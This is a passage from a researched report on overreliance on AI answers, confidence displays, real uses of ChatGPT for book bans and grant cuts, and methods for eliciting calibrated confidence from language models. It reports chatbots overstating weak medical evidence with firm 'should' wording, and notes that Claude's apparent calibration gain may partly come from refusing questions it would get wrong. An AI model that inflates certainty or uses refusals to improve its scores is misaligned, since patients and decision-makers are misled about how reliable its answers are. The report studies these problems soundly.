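The other three experiments also tested incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost by declining. In the third of these, the AI's answer appeared without participants having to ask for it.

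| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no incentive | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request, incentive | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, no incentive | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, repeated reminders of incentive | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, no incentive | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
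| AI shown automatically, repeated reminders of incentive | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants who had the AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

Incentives made people somewhat more careful. People asked for the AI's advice less often, and those with access to it gave more correct answers. When the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, participants with AI also declined to answer more often, but still far less often than those without AI.

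The payment rule made answering worthwhile only when the answer was more than 50% likely to be right, and participants could avoid any loss by declining every question. In the experiment with repeated reminders and AI on request, participants lost an average of about half a cent per question without AI and about 6 cents with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that people may have kept the same threshold but misjudged how likely the AI was to be right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants who had no incentive rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Under the payment rule, someone who feels 76% sure should answer. The researchers acknowledge that the mechanism remains open.

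They also argue that sensible reliance on a good tool cannot explain the result, because the AI was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that. Several leading models often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly, so expecting a right answer was not obviously unreasonable. The experiments show that people failed to recognize bad advice, but not how often they would say "I don't know" with an AI that is usually right. The experiments also did not compare the AI's advice with advice from a person or a search engine, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

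The loan specialists gave too little weight to a model that was usually right, while the film participants gave too much to one that was nearly always wrong. One likely reason is that the specialists had their own opinion of each applicant, backed by years of experience, whereas few people remember what vehicle a character drives in a film. The film participants also received a finished answer they could copy, but the specialists received a probability and had to combine it with what they already thought. Only the specialists were given figures on how well their model performed.

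### Confidence levels beside the answer

Displaying a confidence level might make people more careful with wrong answers. The film experiments did not test this, but Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) studied confidence displays with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug.

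Some participants saw no indicator. Others saw a label for high or low confidence, a more prominent bubble with the same information, a figure of 85% or 30%, a set of source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

Displaying high confidence raised the average rating of perceived accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so displayed confidence influenced ratings about as much as whether the answer was true. The effect of confidence did not differ detectably between labels, bubbles, percentages and sentences.

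Percentages produced the lowest initial trust of all the indicators, and plain labels the highest. Higher trust does not make labels better, because many of the answers were wrong. The confidence levels were also unrelated to whether the answers were right, so the experiment could not test whether accurate confidence levels help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

After participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer detectably affected their trust. Trust fell much more after a wrong answer than it rose after a right one. It also fell more when the chatbot had expressed high confidence, though this may be partly because trust started higher. Warren and colleagues conclude that chatbots should err on the side of stating too little confidence.

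An older experiment found a much clearer effect. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), participants made predictions and could switch to an AI's predictions. Those who saw the AI's confidence relied on the AI significantly more when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to rely on it less when its confidence was below 60%. Participants who did not see the AI's confidence relied on the AI about equally at all confidence levels.

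The studies' designs probably explain much of this difference. Participants in the older study saw high and low figures in turn, so they could compare a 90% with a 55%, and they had to act on them. Those in the newer study saw only one figure and just had to give an opinion.

In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that people understood a confidence percentage in several incompatible ways, which may be another reason why a number can have little effect. Some thought it was the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

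These readings lead to different decisions. If a chatbot says it is 85% confident that a policy covers a burst pipe, a homeowner who reads the figure as a probability will allow for a 15% chance of having to pay. A homeowner who thinks the system has already checked will treat the answer as a certain "yes", even if the 85% is accurate. The researchers recommend explaining what the figure means and how the system calculated it.

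Most chatbot answers don't give a numerical confidence level, so people have to judge the model's confidence from its prose. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers. With the models' usual explanations, readers overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, the gap between readers' confidence and the model's narrowed, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

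## Observation of systems in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, in which researchers choose the questions and usually know the answers. Researchers know much less about the verdicts that organizations act on, because organizations rarely publish their prompts or the model's replies. The two best-documented cases below became public through local newspapers and a lawsuit.

### Ambiguity collapse

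Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a problem with such verdicts that they call ambiguity collapse. It occurs when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion and argument through which people normally decide what the term means. Their account is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens.

Their "ambiguity" covers words with several meanings and words with fuzzy boundaries. "Sudden" can be both, since it may mean "quick" or "unexpected", and there is no set limit on how long a leak can last and still count as quick. The insurer can choose a meaning by adding a definition to the prompt, but even a detailed definition leaves borderline cases for the model to decide.

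The paper sorts the harms into three levels. At the process level, people lose the chance to think a question through and to have a say in what a contested word means. At the output level, the answer gives its reader a distorted or incomplete picture. At the ecosystem level, the effects of many answers combine. For example, researchers may use a model to label posts as "toxic", and later studies may treat those labels as the truth.

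One output-level harm is the loss of residuals, the cases that a set of categories handles badly. Some residuals lie between two categories, so either label is defensible and a rater's response set would contain both. Others lie outside the scheme, so no label fits and the response set would be empty. After a model labels a residual, the case looks like any other. The insurer's records list the nine-day drip as "sudden", the same label they give to pipes that burst in a second.

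When a system assigns a doubtful file to a category, the clerk can no longer see that it was doubtful, and the insurer may never learn that its policy is unclear. If many files are hard to place, the categories probably need work, but a system that places every file hides this. Researchers who sort interview extracts into themes depend on such hard cases. They may put them under "miscellaneous" and return to them later, sometimes to revise the themes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that automatic labeling can displace this work.

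Adding a probability would restore only part of the lost information. "Sudden, 53%" shows that the file was a close call, but not whether the doubt was about how long the leak lasted or what "sudden" means. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that users may instead need a short explanation of why the case could go either way. One of their examples is the US tax agency's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks yes-or-no questions such as whether an expense is "necessary". A taxpayer with unusual circumstances may rely on the result and later learn that courts disagree. The tool follows a fixed tree of questions, so a rigid format can cause this harm without a language model.

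The paper concedes that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful, and that people and institutions do so all the time. It treats the choice as a problem only when it leads to one of the listed harms. Institutions, however, usually have procedures for challenging a decision. In an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", Judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model what the word ordinarily means. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the model answered yes to some prompts and no to others. A judge would normally weigh the competing definitions and publish reasons that others can criticize or appeal. But an organization that uses a model can also let people appeal, so the risk depends partly on how it handles the verdicts.

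### Library books in Iowa

The Gazette reported that a 2023 Iowa law required school library books to suit the students' age and contain no "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent in the Mason City school district, said staff could not feasibly read every book and the district was using a "defensible process" instead.

That process relied on ChatGPT. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the district screened its entire catalogue, but *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023) reports that Exman entered a list of about 50 commonly banned books. Exman put the number at just over 40. The district had first dropped books challenged for reasons other than sexual content, and then books it did not own.

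For each remaining title, the district asked ChatGPT whether the book described or depicted a sex act. Staff removed every book for which ChatGPT answered "yes", according to Hagy (2023) in *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books explains why*. The district removed 19 books.

How explicit a book is and what age it suits are matters of degree, but the law bans a book for a single description of a sex act. The legislature chose that cut-off, and the district copied it into the prompt. ChatGPT's "yes" also hid uncertainty about what the book contained, because the prompt gave only the title and the answer depended on what the model had learned about the book. Someone could have settled many cases by reading the relevant chapter, but others would have remained borderline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of the Bible, which has passages that only allude to sex acts.

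District officials removed books based on the answers. After The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the list included *Friday Night Lights*, a bestseller by its former reporter Buzz Bissinger, the district reversed that ban. An author with a newspaper's attention is better able to get a verdict changed than a student who wants to borrow the book.

### Canceled humanities grants

In a much larger case, the US government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in early April 2025. The NEH funds scholars, writers and cultural institutions. McMahon (2026) describes the process in a federal court opinion, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

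The agency's staff first rated each grant "low", "medium", "high" or "not applicable" for its connection to subjects that President Trump's executive orders had targeted, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, then looked for more grants to cut among those rated "not applicable".

Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No.", give a brief explanation, and stay under 120 characters. Fortune (2026) reports that the prompt also banned the phrases "this initiative" and "this description", perhaps so that Fox could paste the explanations into a spreadsheet. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it.

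The words "at all" set the cut-off as low as possible. Grants that staff would have rated "low" should get a "Yes", as should those they would have rated "high". A "Yes" could therefore be a correct answer to Fox's question and still give almost no reason to cancel the grant. For example, ChatGPT flagged a history of American women in Paris, which relates to DEI if studies of women in general do. Other answers are hard to defend even at this cut-off. ChatGPT flagged a study of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes, on the grounds that the industry had influenced municipal officials.

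Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications. Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros* quotes the opinion, in which the judge found that Fox put ChatGPT's explanations into the final spreadsheets used to identify grants for termination. The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, wrote to Fox that "it's your decision" whether to stop funding the listed projects, according to the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs (ACLS, 2026).

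It is unclear how many grants officials would have kept without ChatGPT. Before using it, Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". In March, Cavanaugh had sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years that still had money to recover, and McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate". If officials meant to cancel nearly everything, ChatGPT's verdicts mainly gave them reasons for a decision they had already made.

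Grant recipients sued. In May 2026, 13 months after the terminations, McMahon ruled them unlawful, and LCW reports that the court ordered the government to rescind the notices. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this, writing in a passage quoted by SDNY Blog that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". The sequence of events supports her, since the staff's scale distinguished degrees of relevance, Fox's prompt removed those distinctions, and nobody meaningfully reviewed whether the explanations made sense.

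### Scores for job applicants

The evidence on hiring consists mostly of allegations. In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold, whose software many large employers use. They allege that Eightfold secretly scored applicants' "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5 (National Law Review, *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, 2026) and that they had no chance to correct errors (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). Eightfold replied that it makes software for employers' internal use and that the federal law on consumer reports does not cover it (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026).

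The dispute concerns disclosure and the right to correct errors, so even a ruling for the applicants might not show whether the scores overstated the evidence. It is also unclear whether a language model produced the scores. If the allegations are true, the case shows that a graded score can be harder to contest than a plain "no", because applicants cannot challenge a score they do not know exists.

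### How often, and compared with whom

These cases cannot show how often verdicts overstate the evidence in practice. They became public because somebody objected, and nobody has counted the schools, agencies and employers that used a model without attracting attention. Some of these users may have used it well, and others may have made errors that no one noticed.

The cases also don't show whether people would have done better. In Iowa, Exman said the state had given no clear guidance and teachers were nervous, according to District Administration's *How this Iowa district deployed AI to ban 19 books*. Nervous staff working without ChatGPT might have removed more than 19 books. At the NEH, staff made finer distinctions than Fox's prompt allowed, but Fox's own keyword search was at least as crude as the prompt. How well people do without a model therefore depends heavily on who does the work.

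### Health answers that overstate thin evidence

Studies of health answers come closer to measuring how often chatbots overstate evidence, because they examine a defined set of answers. Medical guidelines also state how strong the evidence is, so researchers can compare a chatbot's wording with an expert grade. However, these studies use questions that researchers wrote rather than patients' real conversations.

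In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) took 59 recommendations from four European guidelines on colorectal disease and wrote a short patient case for each. They asked GPT-5.2, through its ordinary web interface, for the most appropriate management under current guidelines. The advice agreed with the guideline in 54 cases. Three experts also judged whether the wording of the advice suited the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. They found it suitable for 38 of the 44 strong recommendations but only 5 of the 15 weak ones. A typical fault was to write "should" or "must" where the guideline was tentative.

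The overall result, 44 suitable answers out of 59, does not show this problem. If the experts had judged answers only on whether they matched the strength of the recommendation, a model that always used firm wording would also have scored 44, by matching all of the strong recommendations and none of the weak ones.

This is better evidence of overstatement than the experiment that added warnings to exam questions that were already complete, because here the guideline panels had judged the support weak. But there were only 15 weak recommendations, each answered once, and the experts knew the official grades when they judged the wording. When the researchers told the model to consider those grades and adjust its wording, the number of suitable answers rose to 56. Much of the overstatement therefore came from how the model answered an ordinary question rather than from an inability to express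 the grades.

Models can also overstate evidence when they have the original studies. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. The models answered 284 questions about whether a treatment made an outcome more or less common, choosing from "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". They did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", often choosing a firmer answer that seemed plausible.

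The response format cannot explain this reluctance, since it included an "uncertain" option. Some errors may reflect unfamiliarity with Cochrane's conventions, because the basic prompt gave little guidance. But the models were still not skeptical enough when a second prompt told them to grade the evidence. The paper reports that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies agreed with the review's conclusion, but 41% of the time when none did. That comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used DeepSeek V3 to decide whether each study agreed.

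A broader audit, described in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, put 250 health questions to five chatbots in February 2025. Half the answers were problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead a reader to ineffective treatment or harm. The answers were consistently confident, with few caveats, and the chatbots refused only two questions. But the researchers designed the questions to push chatbots toward misinformation, so the rate of problematic answers in everyday use may be lower.

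More recent chatbots can discuss uncertainty well on some topics. In *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses*, ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5 for mentioning areas of uncertainty when they answered questions about intermittent fasting for people with chronic kidney disease. This is an easier test than the one Maida and colleagues used, because an answer can mention uncertainty and still present a weak recommendation as an instruction.

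Few of these studies include a human comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries experts had written for a medical publication. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the numbers, used the present tense or recommended an action. For example, "patients in the trial improved" might become "the treatment helps patients". The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries were not detectably broader than the articles.

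A change of tense alone is a minor fault, and the OpenAI and DeepSeek models in this comparison are now old. In a separate test on 100 medical abstracts, 20% of the originals had a broad conclusion, compared with 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 19% of Claude 2's. Asking ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies raised its figure to 80%. The experts also set a high standard for comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier studies in which scientists and science reporters often exaggerated findings too, so a model that exaggerates more than a specialist may still exaggerate no more than the news article a patient would otherwise read.

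## Reading a graded judgment out of a model

Most users of a language model cannot retrain it, but they can change how they question it and how they read its answers. For example, Maida and colleagues made the wording of GPT-5.2's medical advice fit the evidence much better by telling it to consider the official grades. Other methods use the token probabilities of the written answer, or collect several answers instead of one.

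### Averaging a judge's scores

When a model judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability to every score before it writes one. Suppose it rates two answers with the following probabilities.

| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Likeliest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |
| Answer B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.70 |

A judge that always writes its likeliest score gives both answers a 4, so they tie. The mean weights each score by its probability, which for answer A gives

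3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.40 = 4.35

If someone drew one score at random from each row, A would be ahead 57% of the time and B 6%, so there is a clear preference for A despite the tie.

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this with GPT-4o and three small open models as judges, on pairs of answers with a known preferred answer. Using the mean identified the preferred answer more often than using the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. The cases share the same four judges and two collections of questions, so they are not independent.

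The gain comes mostly from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, without written reasoning, using the mean score instead of the most likely one raised its accuracy on the larger collection from 84% to 88%. The most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half right. The mean chose correctly on 72% of those pairs, which added 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points. On a finer scale, from 1 to 99, the most likely scores tied more often, on 20% of the pairs, and their accuracy fell to 82%.

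*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that averaging usually works better than taking the most likely score. The best range of scores varied with the judge and the task, which is another reason to doubt that the 0 to 20 scale Dai and Wang recommend suits every task.

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring often made the scores worse. With the mean, judges did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 scoring cases. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this to a loss of spread, because a judge that has written out one argument mostly gives scores that fit it. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores was 0.10 without reasoning and 0.04 with it. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) similarly reports that the open model OLMo2-32B agreed better with human raters when it gave its score before the explanation.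 Scoring first also cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10.

Small judges that had to name the better of two answers were an exception. Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on the smaller collection, for example, fell from 75% to 33% without written reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one reasoning prompt per setting, and the judges they tested are now old, so a newer judge is worth testing both with and without written reasoning.

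Judges that compare two answers often favor one position, so researchers usually show each pair twice, in both orders. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders before picking a winner, instead of picking a winner in each order, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 57% to 73% when it could also declare a tie. But the squared error got worse, because this method names a winner even when the model prefers different answers in the two orders. Reporting the averaged preference as a number avoided most of that increase in error.

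### Access to token probabilities

Averaging takes a single call to the model and no extra text, but it needs token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. Others return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which tests models that judge images, assigns a probability of 0.00001 to any score not among those 20.

For a yes-or-no verdict, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that amount to "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no". If "Yes" has 0.50, "YES" has 0.02 and "No" has 0.28, the result is 0.52/0.80, or 65%. Only a comparison with known outcomes can show whether that figure is also the chance that the pipe burst.

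The calculation can fail without warning if the software reads the wrong token. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a judge that scored texts from 0 to 100 but wrote each digit as a separate token. A method that read only the first token would have read 85 as 8 and rejected every text for its low score. The researchers noticed the problem before scoring anything and used the written scores instead, although this gave them round numbers.

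Averaging also keeps any bias in the probabilities. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that on a scale from 0 to 4, several Qwen2.5 models put the most probability on 2, while human raters most often chose 3. The mean doesn't show how spread out the scores are. A judge that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5 has the same mean as one that puts all of it on 3, so a system that sends doubtful items to a person should keep the whole distribution.

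### Weighting the digits of a stated confidence

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) apply the same idea to written confidence in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. They asked Qwen3-32B to label texts from four datasets and state its confidence as a percentage. One dataset had 872 movie reviews to label as positive or negative. On these, the model used only eight confidence values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half its ratings were 95.

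This limits anyone who wants to accept only confident labels. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the reviews left labels that were 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the user had to move to the next available cut-off, which rejected 39.7%.

Their remedy uses the probability of every digit the model might have written:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Both sums run over the digits 0 to 9. Suppose the model writes "95", but its probabilities were 0.7 for 9, 0.2 for 8 and 0.1 for 7 in the tens digit, and 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0 in the units digit. The first sum is 63 + 16 + 7 = 86 and the second is 4, so the confidence becomes 90 instead of 95.

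With these finer values, the user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the reviews, which saves about 100 labels. The 98% target makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since plain confidence had come within 0.1 percentage points of that target with 23.6% of the reviews rejected.

The formula is approximate because it treats the two digits as independent. The model's probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit it has just written, and a standard service does not show what they would have been after a different tens digit. The error is usually small because the tens digit has the most effect on the result. As printed, the formula also covers only two-digit answers, so software has to handle 100 separately.

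### How a straight line reversed the ranking

To compare methods like these, researchers plot the accuracy of the remaining answers as the user rejects more of the least confident ones. A larger area under this curve is better. The table shows the average results for Qwen3-32B on the four datasets, with cost as a multiple of the cost of asking for the label alone.

| Method | Area, straight lines | Area, steps | ECE | Cost |
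|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| One stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Two candidates with confidence | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Mean stated confidence, four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Digit weighting | not given | 0.736 | 0.234 | 1.7 |

The two area columns differ because a method with few confidence values produces only a few points on the curve. Linear interpolation joins those points with straight lines, as if accuracy rose steadily between them. Suppose 70% of the answers share the highest confidence and 80% of those are right. No cut-off can separate these answers, so their accuracy stays at 80%. But by convention the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the user rejects everything, so a straight line to that point averages 90% over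 the last 70% of the curve. Interpolation therefore adds 0.07 to the area, even though no user could obtain the higher accuracy.

Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy constant until the next real cut-off. With this correction, agreement among four samples fell from first to last of the five existing methods, and from first to last of four with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Merdjanovska and colleagues found straight-line interpolation in the published code of several earlier studies, so some of their rankings may be wrong too.

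With the stepwise method, digit weighting had the largest area under the curve, but it beat the average of four stated confidences by only 0.002. Its advantage is that it takes a quarter as much compute. It reduced calibration error only from 0.235 to 0.234, so its figures still need to be checked against known outcomes.

Other studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability works better. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the result can depend on how researchers measure the two, even for the same answers.

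### Several candidates and full distributions

When a model rates only one answer, its rating may not account for the alternatives. With a multi-candidate prompt, the model must give two or more answers and a probability for each. With a full-distribution prompt, it must list all plausible answers, including "None of the above" if the options aren't fixed in advance, with probabilities that sum to 1. Both methods work through any text interface in a single call, but the replies are longer than for a single rating.

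*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared these prompts on three sets of multiple-choice questions and two of open questions. The table gives ECE for three of the models tested.

| Model and questions | One answer | Two candidates | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1, open | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3, multiple choice | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
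| DeepSeek-V3, open | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |

The full distribution also separated right answers from wrong ones better. GPT-4.1's AUROC on the multiple-choice questions rose from 0.65 with one answer to 0.76 with the full distribution, and its accuracy hardly changed.

Removing the instruction that probabilities sum to 1 raised GPT-4.1's calibration error on multiple-choice questions from 0.136 to 0.223, and removing "None of the above" raised Qwen3-4B's error on open questions from 0.331 to 0.501. Using software to divide the probabilities by their total afterwards sometimes improved calibration further, but it lowered GPT-4.1's AUROC on open questions from 0.72 to 0.67.

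The method failed on competition mathematics. Qwen3-4B got 73% of the problems right when it rated one answer but 67% when it had to give a distribution, and its calibration error rose from 0.24 to 0.31. Wang, Ma and Liu suggest this is because a mathematical derivation leads to one result, leaving few natural alternatives to list. *DirEAG* (2026) reports a related fault in Mistral, which sometimes gave the highest confidence to one candidate and then derived a different, correct answer in its explanation.

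A prompt can also ask the model for several estimates of the same probability and a weight for each. In Jhang's experiments, this made extreme answers less common. The weighted average responded more to the evidence than a plain average did in 14 of the 15 configurations.

### Asking more than once

Repeated sampling also needs only text, but five samples take about five times as much compute as one. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested it with Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on three sets of open questions. They grouped answers with the same meaning and combined the confidence stated for each group.

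| Prompt | AUROC, one reply | AUROC, five replies | ECE, one reply | ECE, five replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a number | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Two candidates | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Full distribution | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Confidence in words | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

On average, sampling five replies improved the results for every prompt, and it helped the plain prompt more than the one asking for a full distribution. Methods that used only the agreement among sampled answers, without stated confidence, reached an AUROC of at most 0.78.

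Sampling made calibration worse where the model was already nearly always right. GPT-5-mini correctly answered about 95% of the questions in CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages. Its calibration error was 0.01 with one reply and 0.11 with five. Wang and Zhang attribute the increase to odd replies, since even a few pull the combined confidence well below the true accuracy.

Sampling did much better here than in the classification tests of Merdjanovska and colleagues, perhaps because of the type of question. A model guessing a name can produce five different names, but a model choosing between "positive" and "negative" often repeats the same answer. Four samples also allow only a few levels of agreement.

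Another approach asks about rival answers in separate conversations. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, observe that a model with little knowledge of a person might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and another 60% to 1990. They divide the confidence in the chosen answer by the total for all the candidates, provided that the total exceeds 1:

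adjusted confidence = c(answer) / max(1, total confidence)

For the burst pipe, a model that separately gives 80% to a burst and 60% to an older leak would end up with 80/140, or 57%, for the burst. The full method also reduces the weight of rivals that mean the same thing and averages the result with the agreement among repeated samples. It reduced calibration error by an average of 0.077 on trivia questions and 0.092 on a harder factual test, compared with the best alternative. With ten calls to the model, it did better than measuring agreement among 100 samples. But the method cannot correct a firm misconception, because a model that gives high confidence to a popular myth will give little to the rival answers.

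### Confidence in ordinary words

The easiest method is to tell the model to hedge when it is unsure. By default, models rarely hedge. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT misidentified the sources of news excerpts 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its replies.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured the effect of such an instruction on difficult factual questions. They trained a small program on people's ratings of hedged sentences and used it to convert the wording of each answer into a number. The instruction reduced Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20 and raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82. Confidence read from the wording this way was much better than the confidence the model stated as a number. For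 GPT-5, the calibration error fell only from 0.471 to 0.467.

Claude's improvement may partly come from refusing more questions. Tao and colleagues excluded refusals from the calibration error and counted them as zero confidence when computing the AUROC. A model that refuses questions it would get wrong therefore improves on both measures, even if it gets no better at choosing its hedges.

Hedging words also mean different things to different people. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%. Tao and colleagues' program predicts an average reading, and they tested it only on sentences that had at least three ratings left after a filter removed outliers. Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a model's hedge also changes from one task to another.

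A system can avoid part of this problem by estimating a number first and then choosing words to match it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a word list for this purpose. One model proposes hedges, another puts each hedge into 20 sentences about claims that nobody can verify, and the researchers collect confidence scores for the sentences. They keep a distribution of scores for each hedge instead of a single value. The list makes the choice of words consistent, but it can't make the original number more accurate.

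### A worked request

An insurer could combine several of these methods in one request about the burst pipe:

> List the plausible causes of this damage, including "none of these", with probabilities that add up to 100%. Explain the strongest case for the main alternative. Name the finding that would change your answer most, and give the new probabilities for each possible result. Do not recommend whether to pay.

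Suppose the model assigns a probability of 65% to a burst that night, 30% to an older leak and 5% to anything else. It cites the December water bill as the best evidence for an older leak. It also recommends that a plumber check for corrosion around the hole, because corrosion would lower the probability of a burst that night to 20% and clean metal would raise it to 80%.

The insurer can check whether these figures fit together. If x is the chance of finding corrosion, then

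0.20x + 0.80(1 − x) = 0.65

so x must be 25%. If the model, asked separately, says that corrosion is 60% likely, at least one of its figures is wrong.

The claims department can then check the reply against its 50% cut-off for a burst, and the fraud team can check the same reply against its 5% cut-off for an older leak. Both figures are above their cut-offs, so inspecting the pipe before paying would be sensible.

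Researchers have tested some parts of this request. There is good evidence for asking for probabilities that sum to 100%, with a "none of these" option, but it comes from factual and medical questions, not claim files. Asking for a second candidate also usually improved calibration, though those experiments did not require a written case for it. None of the studies described here tested whether asking what evidence would change the answer improves the probabilities. Jhang showed that models usually move in the right direction when they receive new evidence, which is different from predicting what evidence would move them.

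Leaving the cut-off to the user follows from the theory of decisions with different costs, but the loan experiment showed that people can misuse an accurate probability. An insurer that knows its costs could have software apply the cut-off and show the clerk both the result and the probability.

For the nine-day drip, the insurer could instead ask the model what share of adjusters would call it "sudden". Jhang cites work by Meister and colleagues in which models estimated the spread of people's opinions better when they wrote out the estimate than when researchers read it from token probabilities.

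## Training models to state graded judgments

The methods in the previous section leave the model unchanged. A developer can instead train it to state confidence ratings that match how often it is right. Such training can improve calibration without making the ratings more useful, because a model that gives every answer the same rating can still be perfectly calibrated.

### Rewards for an honest probability

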